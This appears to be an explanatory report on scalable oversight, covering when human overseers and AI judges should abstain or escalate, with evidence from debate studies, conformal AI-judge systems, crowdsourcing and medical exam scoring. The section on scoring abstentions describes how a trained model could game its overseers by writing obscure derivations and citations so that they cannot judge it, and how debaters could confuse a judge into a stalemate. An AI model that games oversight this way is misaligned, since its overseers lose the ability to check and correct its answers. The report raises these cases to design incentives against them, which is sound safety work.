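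In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they stated 90% confidence or more. In human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. If overseers like these escalated whenever they were less than 95% sure, about one in eight of the verdicts they kept would be wrong. Below 90%, judges of human debates were underconfident, so a threshold in that range would have made them escalate cases they could have decided.

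In a third of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped too early, after a single round in 25% of them and immediately after changing their mind in another 8%. Either way, neither debater could reply to the reasoning that settled the verdict. This is close to under-escalation, because the judge decided the case without using help that was readily available. But another round brings more argument from the same two debaters and the judge still decides, whereas escalation hands the decision to an expert.

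Michael and colleagues suggest a compulsory extra round after the first one and after any change of mind. An organiser could similarly require overseers to read a counterargument before approving an answer they had just been about to reject. The third of mistakes is only about eight debates, though, and the number of correct verdicts after one round matters as much. If most one-round verdicts are correct, a compulsory round will mainly slow people down.

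### AI judges that defer

*Trust or Escalate* (2025) describes a system in which AI judges compare pairs of responses. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to a stronger model, and then to the strongest if the second model is also unsure. If the strongest model is unsure too, the system abstains. The organiser chooses how often the system's verdicts should match the majority of human raters, and gets a statistical guarantee that they will match that often.

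The system first estimates the model's confidence by having it imitate several human raters, each represented by a few examples of their past preferences, and measuring how far these simulated raters agree. Asking GPT-4 to state its confidence worked poorly because it was overconfident. On one dataset, GPT-4's average calibration error was 9.5 percentage points with simulated raters and 21.5 with stated confidence. Discrimination, measured as for Ana and Ben, was 72% and 55% respectively.

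The organiser then sets the threshold using a small calibration set of pairs that people have already judged. Suppose the organiser will accept disagreement with people on 10% of verdicts. They start with a very strict threshold, such as 99.9%, and count how many of the judge's verdicts pass it and how many of those disagree with people. They use these counts to calculate the highest plausible true disagreement rate. If it is below 10%, they relax the threshold slightly and repeat, stopping before the rate exceeds 10%.

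The safety margin matters. In tests on summaries of online posts with a target of 90% agreement, a version that used GPT-4 alone and ignored the margin met the target in only 48% of 1,000 random trials. The full system met it in 91%. The cost is that it decides fewer pairs:

| Target agreement with people | Pairs the system decides |
|---|---|
| 70% | 96% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 95% | 29% |

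*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the idea to factual answers, where the judge may lack a piece of information. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains only if it is still unsure. In one test with an allowed error rate of 20%, the judge accepted about 45% of its first verdicts without searching. The system flags the remaining doubtful answers for human review, but Badshah and colleagues did not carry out that review.

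*SCOPE* (2026) and *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) offer similar guarantees for comparisons between two responses. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the judge first narrows several responses to a shortlist, then picks a winner only if it can certify the choice. A shortlist could also help a human expert by leaving fewer responses to read.

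### Could a person's threshold be set the same way?

The same procedure works for an overseer who states a probability with each verdict. Suppose an organiser wants at most 20% of the verdicts an overseer keeps to be wrong, and the overseer answers 100 gold questions with these results:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Wrong | Observed error rate | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
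| 95% or more | 20 | 1 | 5% | 18% |
| 90% or more | 40 | 3 | 8% | 16% |
| 80% or more | 60 | 7 | 12% | 19% |
| 70% or more | 80 | 14 | 18% | 24% |

The last column gives the error rate at which results this good would occur only 10% of the time. The organiser works down the table and stops at 80%, the last row where this rate is below the limit. They would have chosen 70% if they had used the observed error rates. The method doesn't require good calibration, so it would work even for Ben, who is overconfident.

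Strict error limits require many gold questions. Even an overseer who makes no mistakes needs 11 verdicts above the threshold to show an error rate below 20%, 22 to show one below 10%, and 45 to show one below 5%. Running an AI judge on a few hundred calibration items costs little. A person needs hours to answer that many, although the organiser can reuse the expert's answers for the next overseer. Pooling results from several overseers saves time, but the guarantee then covers only their average, so Carla's accuracy could mask Dan's errors.

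Workers' accuracy also changes over time. Workers in Jain and colleagues' pool were right 75% of the time in the first round and 83% in a later one, after more practice. A threshold set in the first round would have made the later workers defer too often, and one set when workers are fresh may be too low when they are tired. The organiser would have to keep mixing in gold questions and recalculating the threshold.

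The organiser calculates an AI judge's confidence from its outputs, but human overseers report their own and can also adjust it to suit the escalation rule. If they learn that anything below 80% goes to the pharmacist, they can report 81% to keep a case or 79% to pass it on. The payment rule therefore has to keep rewarding honest probabilities after the organiser has set the threshold.

The guarantee holds only on average, across items like those in the calibration set. An overseer could meet the 20% limit overall and still be wrong on half of the drug interactions they judge themselves. *Trust or Escalate* also guarantees only agreement with people, which suits questions of taste. If most people fall for a fluent wrong answer, a judge that agrees with them will still meet the guarantee, so for knowledge questions an expert has to supply the answers.

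### Sending the AI's doubtful verdicts to people

Jain and colleagues used AI confidence to decide which sentences people should check. Their AI rater searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict on each sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. When confidence was 62% or less, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of several online workers.

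| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of workers alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with workers on the doubtful sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The case goes to judges who are less accurate overall but better where the AI is unsure. In ordinary escalation, the second judge is better overall. The gain is about 30 sentences. This may be a slight overestimate, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it.

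When workers also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of those workers had practised in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the rise. Also showing workers the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the later round with more practised workers, this evidence no longer helped, and seeing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74% to 70%.

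Sending people only the sentences the AI is unsure about misses the errors it makes confidently. The AI rater was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people. No worker saw the other 125 or so, so no one could question the AI's verdict on them. Having people check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts would at least show how common such errors are.

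The workers could have escalated the sentences they were unsure about to the trained fact-checkers, who had already settled the correct answer for every sentence. An organiser could use the confidence ratings that Jain and colleagues collected to test how many of the workers' errors an escalation rule would have sent to the fact-checkers.

### Specialists who only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can settle a case, but several can each judge part of it. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking specialists only about their own field. Suppose an AI chooses between four diagnoses, one each from cardiology, oncology, neurology and infectious disease. The organiser picks one of the specialists at random and asks whether the diagnosis from their field is correct. A yes settles the case, and a no rules out one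 answer without the specialist having to know the right one.

These rejections are enough to estimate the AI's accuracy. Suppose specialists reject one diagnosis in each of 300 cases, and the AI had chosen the rejected diagnosis in 30 of them. A wrong AI answer is equally likely to be any of the three wrong diagnoses that the specialist might have rejected, so about 90 of the AI's answers must be wrong, and its accuracy is 70%. In general, if there are K options and q is the share of cases in which the AI avoided the rejected one,

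accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

With K = 4 and q = 0.9, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

A rejection carries less information than a full answer. If there are K options and the AI's accuracy is A, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections to match the precision of one full answer. At 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 rejections with four options and about 12 with ten. If the organiser asks specialists about 400 cases with four options each, they will confirm about 100 diagnoses and reject about 300. Together, these responses give about the same precision as 178 full answers.

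Yin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice benchmarks, including medical and financial ones, and used the estimates to improve an AI system automatically. The method might let overseers answer a narrower question instead of saying "I cannot judge this." For example, an office manager who can't assess a whole contract may still know whether it names the right supplier.

The organiser has to choose the specialist at random. If specialists could pick which option to reject, they might always pick the least plausible one, which the AI never selects, and the formula would put the AI's accuracy at 100%. The specialists also have to be right about their own field. The method finds only some of the individual errors (30 of the 90 wrong diagnoses in the example), so it suits comparing AI systems better than approving a treatment.

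### What should the AI earn when its overseer abstains?

If developers train an AI on overseers' verdicts, they also have to decide what score an abstention gives the AI. Suppose an approved answer earns 1, a rejected one earns 0 and an abstention earns 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.4 on average if the overseer can check its answer, but 0.5 if the answer is impossible to judge and the overseer abstains. Training reinforces whatever scores better, so the model could learn to give long derivations and cite obscure sources on the questions where it is weakest.

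Forced choice has the same problem, because an overseer who flips a coin gives an unintelligible answer a score of 0.5 on average, and one who trusts the model gives it 1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that AI judges also sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics. If overseers can abstain, the organiser can at least see which answers nobody could judge and change the scores those answers receive.

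The table compares some of the choices. In the first two columns, a model has a 40% chance of being right and can answer clearly or obscurely. In the last, a model has a 90% chance of being right on a question that is too hard for the overseer, however clearly the model writes.

| What an abstention earns the AI | 40%, clear | 40%, obscure | 90%, unavoidably hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
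| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI's average score, here 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| An expert's verdict | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Scoring an abstention as 0 removes the reward for obscurity. But it penalizes a good answer about heart drugs when the overseer knows no cardiology, so the model learns to avoid such answers or simplify them until they are wrong. It also increases the model's gain from winning over a doubtful overseer from 0.5 to 1.

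Dropping the item can be worse than the 0.5 rule, although it looks fairer. Many training methods reinforce an answer according to how far its score is above the model's average, so dropping an item has the same effect as giving it the average score. If that average is 0.7, an answer too obscure to judge is rewarded more than under the 0.5 rule. Comparing each answer only with other answers to the same question would remove most of this advantage. Dropping items also distorts test results. A model that is right on 90% of 50 easy questions and 40% of 50 hard ones scores 65% overall, but it scores 90% if nobody can judge its answers to the hard ones. Dropping items can also discard a lot of data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) discarded ties and kept only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

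Another remedy is to let the model say that it doesn't know, and to reward this more than an answer the overseer can't judge. If admitting ignorance scores 0.5 and an abstention by the overseer scores 0.3, a model with a 40% chance of being right does best to admit ignorance. An obscure answer that makes the overseer abstain always scores less. However, the model with a 90% chance of being right on the hard cardiology question would also score more by claiming ignorance. No fixed score for abstentions can solve this, because the overseer can't tell a needlessly obscure answer from a difficult one.

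Escalation gives the best incentives in the table because an expert can judge the answers that a non-expert can't. It is also the most expensive remedy, but the organiser could escalate only a random fifth of the abstentions, multiply the expert's scores by five and score the rest 0. The 40% model's expected score for an obscure answer is then 0.2 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, the same as for a clear one. However, the variance of the scores is nearly eight times what it would be if the expert judged every item, so training needs more examples.

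A less noisy version rewards every abstention with the share of sampled answers that the expert found correct, so if that share is 40%, an abstention earns 0.4. The model then gains nothing on average from being obscure, but it still gains from being obscure on questions where it has only a 20% chance of being right.

The developer could also reward clarity directly. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) treats "error verifiability" as a measure of quality, meaning roughly how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. It measured this with AI raters, and compared them with 19 undergraduates who judged answers to maths problems. Training a model on such a score would reward explanations that expose its mistakes. But measuring the score requires questions with known answers, and AI raters may follow explanations that an office manager can't.

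In debate, a debater can expose an opponent's obscure argument, but only has a reason to if the scoring rewards it. Michael and colleagues warn that both sides' best arguments might be too complex for the judge, leading to a stalemate. Their debaters scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their side, so a stalemate at 50% scores −1, a win at 90% scores −0.15 and a loss at 10% scores −3.32. With these scores, a debater should prefer a certain stalemate unless it has at least a 73% chance of winning. If one side has a 60% chance and the other 40%, both can expect a higher score from confusing the judge into a stalemate.

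The developer can fix this by setting each debater's reward equal to the probability itself, so that a stalemate gives 0.5, a win 0.9 and a loss 0.1. The stronger side then gets a higher reward if it can make the argument clear enough to judge.

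## Do people use a scored "don't know" option well?

Online labellers and medical students have used scored "don't know" options for years. They generally decline the questions they know least about, though some students also decline questions they could have answered. Most of these people faced a lower confidence threshold for answering than AI oversight would usually need.

### Labellers who could skip

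Shah and Zhou tested the double-or-nothing rule in 2013 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The nine tasks included recognising dog breeds, reading number plates and transcribing speech. For each task, they hired 35 workers under each of three payment rules, for a total of 945 worker-tasks. Workers under the first rule had no skip option and earned a fixed amount for each gold question they got right. Workers under the second could mark "I'm not sure" and earned the double-or-nothing bonus. Workers under the third could also choose between two levels of confidence.

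Five of the tasks were multiple choice. The table gives the confidence threshold for each and the largest bonus, in cents, under the first two rules.

| Task | Options | Threshold | Gold questions | Largest bonus, fixed pay | Largest bonus, double or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the Golden Gate Bridge? | 2 | 67% | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| Which office did this person hold? | 4 | 33% | 4 | 10 | 20 |
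| Which region is this flag from? | 4 | 50% | 8 | 32 | 51 |
| Which texture is this? | 8 | 50% | 4 | 40 | 50 |
| Which breed is this dog? | 10 | 50% | 7 | 56 | 100 |

Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they answered. Under the third rule, answers marked with higher confidence were more often right. The total cost was about the same as under fixed pay, and lower in most tasks. A perfect worker earned more, but many workers lost their bonus by getting even one gold question wrong.

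Skipping leaves fewer answers per question, so Shah and Zhou also checked the labels produced by majority vote. They repeatedly drew groups of 3 to 11 workers for the five multiple-choice tasks and counted the votes. In most cases the groups that could skip produced fewer wrong labels, often half as many or fewer. To see why this can happen, suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question about a photograph of a bridge, and two know the answer while the other three have no idea. If all five must vote, the three will all guess wrong and outvote the other two one time in eight, whereas the label is always right if those three skip.

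Workers had little time to get used to the rule, and Shah and Zhou would not expect moderate changes in the amounts of money to affect the results much. The experiments are therefore a weak test of whether people respond to the threshold, but they show that a skip option with this kind of bonus can produce better labels at no extra cost.

The skip option was also introduced with the new payment rule, so it is unclear which reduced the errors. The instructions changed as well. Workers under double or nothing were told to mark "I'm not sure" for questions they were not sure of, and some may have simply followed this instruction. Others may have looked at the photographs more carefully because one mistake could cost them everything. Careless workers may have avoided the task, since people on Mechanical Turk choose their own work. To separate these causes, an experiment would need a group with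 the skip option and fixed pay, and several groups with the same wording and different thresholds.

*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) warns that workers who earn the same fixed pay for "unsure" as for a label may press "unsure" every time. It suggests using the simple abstention fee instead and treating the label the group settles on as the right answer. Like other schemes that pay for agreement, this rewards overseers who all trust the model.

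### How exams score "don't know"

Medical schools have much more data, because many of their exams use *formula scoring*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) points, where k is the number of options. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point. A student who guesses blindly on four such questions gets one right and three wrong on average, for a total of 0.

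A student whose answer has probability p of being right should expect to gain from giving it when

p − (1 − p)/(k − 1) > 0,

which simplifies to p > 1/k. The confidence threshold is therefore the accuracy of a blind guess, or 25% with four options and 50% with two. Some exams produce the same threshold without penalties. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, describes a rule from 1951 that instead gives 1/k points for a blank.

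*Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues, 2017) includes a typical question, which asks where surgeons usually redirect the fluid in the brain of a patient with hydrocephalus. The options are the venous system, the thoracic duct, the peritoneal cavity and the spinal cord. A student who can rule out only the spinal cord has a one in three chance of guessing correctly, and the guess is worth 0.11 points on average. For a student who can rule out two options, a guess is worth 0.33 points on average. Both students would score higher on average by guessing than by answering "don't know".

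Even a student with no idea of the answer loses nothing on average by guessing. "Don't know" therefore never has a higher expected score than the student's best answer, unless that answer is worse than chance. As a result, exams can reveal people who defer too much, but hardly ever people who defer too little.

### What Dutch medical students held back

The largest body of data comes from the Dutch progress test. Medical students in every year sat the same 200-question test four times a year. The questions were set at the level of a graduating doctor, so first-year students could not be expected to know most of the answers. Tio, Schutte and colleagues (2016) explain in *The progress test of medicine* that the schools kept a question mark ("don't know") option to teach students that they cannot know everything.

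In 2022 the schools switched to a test that adjusts its difficulty to each student's previous answers and has no question mark option. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) examines whether students had been choosing the question mark on questions they knew the answer to. It compares the results of 5,914 students who had taken both kinds of test.

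Suppose Eva and Finn each score 40 on an old-style test of 100 questions with four options each. Eva gets 40 right and leaves 60 blank. Finn answers everything, gets 55 right and loses 15 points for his 45 wrong answers. On the new test, both have to answer every question. If Eva knows nothing about the 60 questions she would have left blank, she will guess 15 of them correctly on average and match Finn's 55. If she can rule out one wrong option on each, she will average 20 and beat him. Students like Eva should therefore overtake students like Finn on the new test if they had partial knowledge of the questions they left blank.

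Among first-year students with the same score on the old test, those who had left more questions blank did better on the new one. Each additional standard deviation of blanks went with a result 0.47 standard deviations higher. The link was weaker in each later year of study, at 0.39, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.22. Novices seem to have been the most overcautious about answering.

Practice with the rule could explain the decline, since students had sat the test many times by their fifth year. Better self-knowledge could also explain it, but van Wijk and colleagues doubt this because an earlier study found that students became worse at judging their own accuracy as they progressed. The five figures also come from five different groups of students instead of one group followed from year to year. The new test differed in other ways too, such as no longer letting students move freely between questions.

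Students in the same year also differed a good deal. Van Wijk and colleagues sorted each year's students statistically into groups with similar results. Two groups of first-year students, with 324 and 360 members, did about equally well on the new test. The larger group had left more questions blank on the old test but still scored higher on it, so its members were probably better at choosing which questions to skip. For 518 fourth-year students, the number of blanks made almost no difference.

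In the fifth year the link was positive overall but mostly negative within the groups, so students who left more blanks than others in their group tended to do worse on the new test. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest that some senior students had learned to use the question mark to hide gaps in their knowledge. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they formed the groups from the same scores they then compared, which can by itself change or reverse a link, and they had no information about what the students were thinking.

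### A randomised test with radiologists

Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, gave 337 trainee radiologists in the Netherlands a test of 200 true-or-false questions, split into two halves. Each trainee took one half with formula scoring and a "don't know" option, then the other half with neither. The researchers randomly chose which half came with the option, so each half has results from both formats.

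From the averages one can work out how the doctors would have done on the questions they declined:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" answers | 26.4% | 29.8% |
| Correct answers with the option | 52.6% | 52.3% |
| Correct answers without it | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| Share of declined questions they would have got right | 49% | 51% |

For the first half, doctors had declined 26.4% of the questions, and removing the "don't know" option raised the share of correct answers by 12.8 percentage points. They therefore got about 49% of the declined questions right, roughly what they would have scored by flipping a coin. With a threshold of 50%, the average doctor lost nothing by using the option.

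This estimate could be off by about five percentage points in either direction. The doctors also always took the format without the "don't know" option second, when they may have been tired. Still, it is the best evidence that people with some training can recognize the questions on which they have no useful knowledge.

Ravesloot and colleagues measured doctors' knowledge by the number of correct answers on the half of the test without a "don't know" option. After allowing for differences such as length of training, knowledge explained 27% of the variation in formula scores, and how often a doctor said "don't know" explained another 8%. Among men with equal knowledge, those who said "don't know" on 10 more questions in every 100 scored 3.9 points lower on average. For women, the difference was 2.5 points.

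On a true-or-false question with a penalty of 1, an answer with probability p of being right is worth 2p − 1 points on average. A loss of 0.39 points per question would therefore make sense if cautious men had declined extra questions they were about 70% likely to get right. That is hard to reconcile with the average of about 50%. The mismatch may be partly because 100 true-or-false questions measure knowledge only roughly. Some of the doctors who often said "don't know" probably knew less than their results on the other half suggested, which would make caution seem to lose more points than it did.

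The result also bears on loss aversion. With the average values Geng and colleagues took from earlier experiments, the theory predicts that people facing a 50% threshold will skip any question on which they are less than 76% confident. If the doctors had done this, and had judged their own accuracy perfectly, they would have been right on 63% of the questions they declined, assuming their confidence on those questions was spread evenly between 50% and 76%. Either they were much less loss-averse than the theory predicts, or they were also overconfident and would have been right only half the time on questions they felt 63% sure of. An organiser would want to know which, because someone whose caution and overconfidence cancel out at one threshold may make poor choices at another.

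Tio and colleagues report a simpler test, in which students who chose the question mark also indicated the answer they thought most likely. Counting these guesses raised the share of correct answers, which Tio and colleagues take as a sign that students had unused partial knowledge. But blind guesses would also raise that share, so the accuracy of the guesses should be compared with chance, as in the table above.

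### Do the scores become more reliable?

A "don't know" option removes the luck of blind guesses, so it might make scores more reliable. A test's *reliability* is how closely its ranking of people would match their ranking on a similar test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual alternative to formula scoring is *number-right scoring*, which counts only correct answers, so students should answer every question.

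Ravesloot and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.74 with formula scoring, which offers a "don't know" option, and 0.62 with number-right scoring, which does not. Formula scoring was more reliable in nine of ten comparisons, and the 100-question number-right test would have needed between 33 and 230 more questions to match it. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues found the opposite when they gave 298 medical students two sets of 100 questions, one with each kind of scoring. Reliability was 0.73 and 0.77 with formula scoring and 0.80 and 0.82 with number-right scoring.

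The two teams calculated reliability differently, and the second team removed faulty questions beforehand. A blind guess is right half the time on the radiologists' true-or-false questions but less often on the second team's questions, which had three or four options, so guessing probably added more noise to the radiologists' results. Judging AI output as right or wrong is closer to the radiologists' test.

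Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues also found seven questions on which the students who chose "I don't know" were at least as able as those who answered correctly. A weaker student can get a question right from a shaky memory or a guess, while a better one sees a complication and chooses "I don't know". An organiser who ranks overseers by how many items they settle would make the mistake of treating abstention as a sign of lower ability.

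Differences in caution are a bigger problem for exams than for labelling. An exam is unfair if two students know the same amount and the bolder one gets a higher mark because of that boldness. An organiser who collects verdicts on AI answers mainly wants the verdicts to be right. If an overseer is cautious, the organiser gets fewer labels or needs more expert time, but the remaining labels are no less accurate.

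### From a low threshold to a high one

Students who hold back knowledge in an exam would not necessarily escalate too often in AI oversight. Suppose an overseer answers whenever they are at least 60% sure and declines otherwise, whatever the scoring rule. On a true-or-false exam with a threshold of 50%, they are too cautious, because they give up points on every question where they are between 50% and 60% sure. In the pharmacist example, where escalating makes sense below 75%, the same habit makes them too bold. When they are 65% sure about ibuprofen and warfarin, they decide for themselves, which is worth $32.50 on average, although escalating would be worth $37.50 after the pharmacist's fee.

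The cautious radiologists are another example. If they had a 70% chance of getting the declined questions right, as estimated, they lost marks by declining them. They would have been correct to decline if the threshold had been 75%.

Nobody knows how much people's use of "don't know" changes with the threshold. Exams almost always use the same formula, so researchers have rarely been able to compare a low threshold with a high one. Few universities would deduct the 3 points for a wrong true-or-false answer that a 75% threshold requires, or the 9 points that a 90% threshold requires.

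Some results from a Portuguese medical school suggest that people may not adjust much to the difficulty of the material. In *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, Leite-Mendes, Delgado and colleagues (2024) studied two exams taken by students from the same year group. Each exam had 100 true-or-false questions with formula scoring.

| | Immunology | Microbiology |
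|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52.6 | 42.5 |
| Wrong | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Blank | 37.5 | 36.2 |
| Share of given answers that were right | 84% | 67% |

Students made twice as many errors in microbiology as in immunology but left about as many questions blank. Under the exam's 50% threshold this did them little harm, since an answer with a 67% chance of being right is still worth giving. With a 75% threshold, overseers who behaved this way would answer far too many of the harder items themselves. The organiser also couldn't tell from their escalation rate that the second batch was harder. Shah and Zhou hope that the pattern of skips will show which questions need an expert. That may work for single questions within a batch, but these exams give reason not to rely on it for comparing whole batches.

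People also say "don't know" when they have nothing to gain from it. In *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option*, McMahon, McClain and colleagues (2024) studied 396 school psychologists, speech therapists and audiologists who took two online quizzes about autism. Wrong answers carried no penalty and "don't know" scored no points, so anyone who wanted a high score should have answered every question. Yet participants left roughly a fifth of the harder quiz unanswered. They may have felt that honesty required it, or they may not have cared about the score. Either motive would also affect salaried overseers who earn nothing extra for each verdict.

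### Who says "don't know"?

Women may use the option slightly more than men. Among the radiologists, women said "don't know" on about 3 more questions per 100 than men with similar training and knowledge. But each "don't know" lowered women's scores less than men's, and overall women did no worse than men under formula scoring. Leite-Mendes and colleagues found no link between gender and blank answers in either Portuguese exam.

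Leite-Mendes and colleagues found that students' willingness to take risks, as measured by a questionnaire, did not predict how many questions they left blank, though researchers often attribute blanks to risk aversion. Scores on a scale for discomfort with ambiguous medical tests did predict blanks in immunology, where students with very high or very low scores left the most. The scores did not predict blanks in microbiology, so the immunology result may be a coincidence. The wording of the instructions can affect the number of blanks. In older work cited by Leite-Mendes and colleagues, students left more questions blank when examiners stressed that the penalty for errors was severe.

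Experience may make people less willing to say "don't know". McMahon and colleagues found that people who had practised longer or had more clinical experience with autism guessed more on one of the autism quizzes, and people who rated their own knowledge more highly guessed more on the other. The tendency to guess was the strongest predictor of scores on both quizzes, ahead of training and experience.

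McMahon and colleagues measured guessing as the number of questions a person answered wrongly, divided by the number they answered wrongly or left open. This counts every error as a guess, including errors the person was sure about. An experienced psychologist who holds an outdated belief about autism would look like a frequent guesser. The distinction between guesses and confident errors matters to an organiser because a higher reward for deferring can discourage only the guesses.

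None of this would let an organiser use someone's gender, job title or personality test to predict whether they will defer too much, so the organiser would still need each person's record on gold questions.

### Reporting part of what one knows

"Don't know" covers everything from complete ignorance to indecision between the last two answers. A person who can rule out three of five drug doses chooses the same option as one who has never heard of the drug. McMahon and colleagues therefore recommend removing the option from knowledge tests and asking people to answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer. Confidence ratings show how sure people are of their chosen answer, but not which other answers they have ruled out.

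*Elimination testing* records this directly. Students cross out every option they believe is wrong, and earn more points the more wrong options they cross out. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, compared it with formula scoring in real exams taken by 683 medical students at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. Questions had five options, and the scores under elimination testing were:

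| Options crossed out | Score if the right answer is still there |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.063 |
| 0 | 0 |

Crossing out the right answer loses 0.25 points. Crossing out x wrong options out of n earns x/((n − x)(n − 1)) points. Each score equals the average result of guessing among the remaining options under formula scoring. With two options left, for example, a guess earns 1 point half the time and loses 0.25 half the time, for an average of 0.375.

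Students who think two options are equally likely therefore do equally well by guessing or by reporting their doubt. But if they lean even slightly towards one, choosing it gives them a higher expected score. A student who is 60% sure of one option and 40% sure of the other expects 0.5 points for choosing the first and only 0.375 for leaving both open. The rule rewards partial knowledge but doesn't give students a reason to reveal all of it.

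Under elimination testing, more than 95% of students expressed doubt between several options at least once, and on average they did so on 15% to 19% of the questions. Compared with formula scoring, blank answers fell by about 5 percentage points and single answers by about 11, while average scores did not change significantly. In the gynaecology exam, women left more blanks than men under formula scoring, but this gap nearly disappeared with elimination testing. In the paediatrics exam, there was no gap under formula scoring.

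In each subject, students in different years of the degree used the two scoring methods, so the groups were not strictly comparable. But the year that used elimination testing in paediatrics used formula scoring in gynaecology, and the other year did the reverse. Blanks fell in both subjects, so a difference between the years is unlikely to explain the drop.

*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) describes a stronger incentive to report doubt. Workers tick every option that could be right. Suppose one worker thinks a photograph shows a cheetah or a leopard, and another thinks it shows a cheetah or a jaguar. If each had to choose one answer, they might say "leopard" and "jaguar", and the organiser wouldn't see that both considered "cheetah" possible. Letting them tick two options reveals this.

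Shah and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make people tick every option they think could be right and no others. If extra ticks are free, workers can add options they know are wrong. But if extra ticks reduce the bonus, workers do better by leaving out an option with a one in a million chance. The researchers get around this by assuming that people treat very small probabilities as zero. Their rule starts from the maximum bonus, cuts it by a fixed share for each extra option ticked on a gold question, and pays no bonus if the worker leaves any right answer unticked.

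If ticking a second option cuts the bonus by 10%, a worker who is 60% sure the answer is "cheetah" and 40% sure it is "leopard" keeps 90% of the bonus by ticking both, but only 60% on average by ticking "cheetah" alone. They should tick both unless they are more than 90% sure of one. When the only options are "right" and "wrong", ticking both is the same as skipping the question, and the rule becomes double or nothing with a 90% confidence threshold.

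Formats like these could save expert time in AI oversight. If an AI system proposes five doses of a drug and an office manager can rule out three from the leaflet, the pharmacist has only two to consider. Yin and colleagues' method of asking specialists to rule out single diagnoses also relies on partial knowledge. But judging every option takes longer. The Belgian students agreed strongly that elimination testing needed more time, averaging 4.4 out of 5, although only about a quarter of them returned the questionnaire.

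Some students and teachers also objected to giving partial credit to someone who had not crossed out a dangerously wrong treatment. An organiser could meet this objection by giving less credit when a dangerous option remains, or by sending every such case to the expert.

A verdict on a single AI answer has only two options, "right" and "wrong", so crossing one out means choosing the other. To record partial knowledge, the organiser would have to split the answer into separate claims. The office manager could then confirm that the leaflet gives the stated dose and leave the claim about weak kidneys to the pharmacist.

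## Do non-experts hand decisions to experts at the right rate?

Unlike a student who answers "don't know" in an exam, an overseer can often pass the question to an expert. If one overseer judges an item alone and the expert costs nothing, passing it on makes sense whenever the expert is more likely to be right. But when several people judge the same item, leaving it to an expert can make the group less accurate, even if the expert is more accurate than every other member.

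### What a group loses by handing over

Suppose an expert judges 70% of AI answers correctly, each non-expert judges 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of non-experts is right 65% of the time with three voters, 68% with five, 71% with seven and 79% with fifteen. Seven non-experts voting together are slightly more accurate than the expert because their errors partly cancel out. If they all hand the decision to the expert, they lose that benefit and accuracy falls from 71% to 70%.

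Suppose the expert and four of these non-experts vote together, and each non-expert can either vote or give their vote to the expert. This is a partial form of escalation, since each transfer gives the expert one extra vote and not the whole decision.

| Non-experts who give the expert their vote | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| One | 72.0% |
| Two or more | 70.0% |

The first transfer helps slightly, because the expert deserves more weight than the others. After the second, the expert holds three of the five votes, so the other two votes cannot change the result.

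Someone who is right 60% of the time should sometimes keep their vote rather than give it to an expert who is right 70% of the time, because a single vote matters only when the others are tied. In a group of five with one expert, a tie among the other four means that two of the expert's three colleagues disagree with the expert, who is right in only 61% of such cases. If one colleague has already given the expert their vote, a tie means that both of the others disagree with the expert, who is then right only 51% of the time. Someone who is 60% sure should therefore hand over their vote if nobody else does, and keep it if a colleague already has.

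These calculations assume independent errors, which is often unrealistic when people check AI output. If seven overseers all accept the same persuasive explanation from a model, their majority is no more accurate than any one of them. Suppose they do this on half the items and judge the other half independently, and each is right 60% of the time on both halves. Their majority is then right 65.5% of the time, and they should leave every item to the expert.

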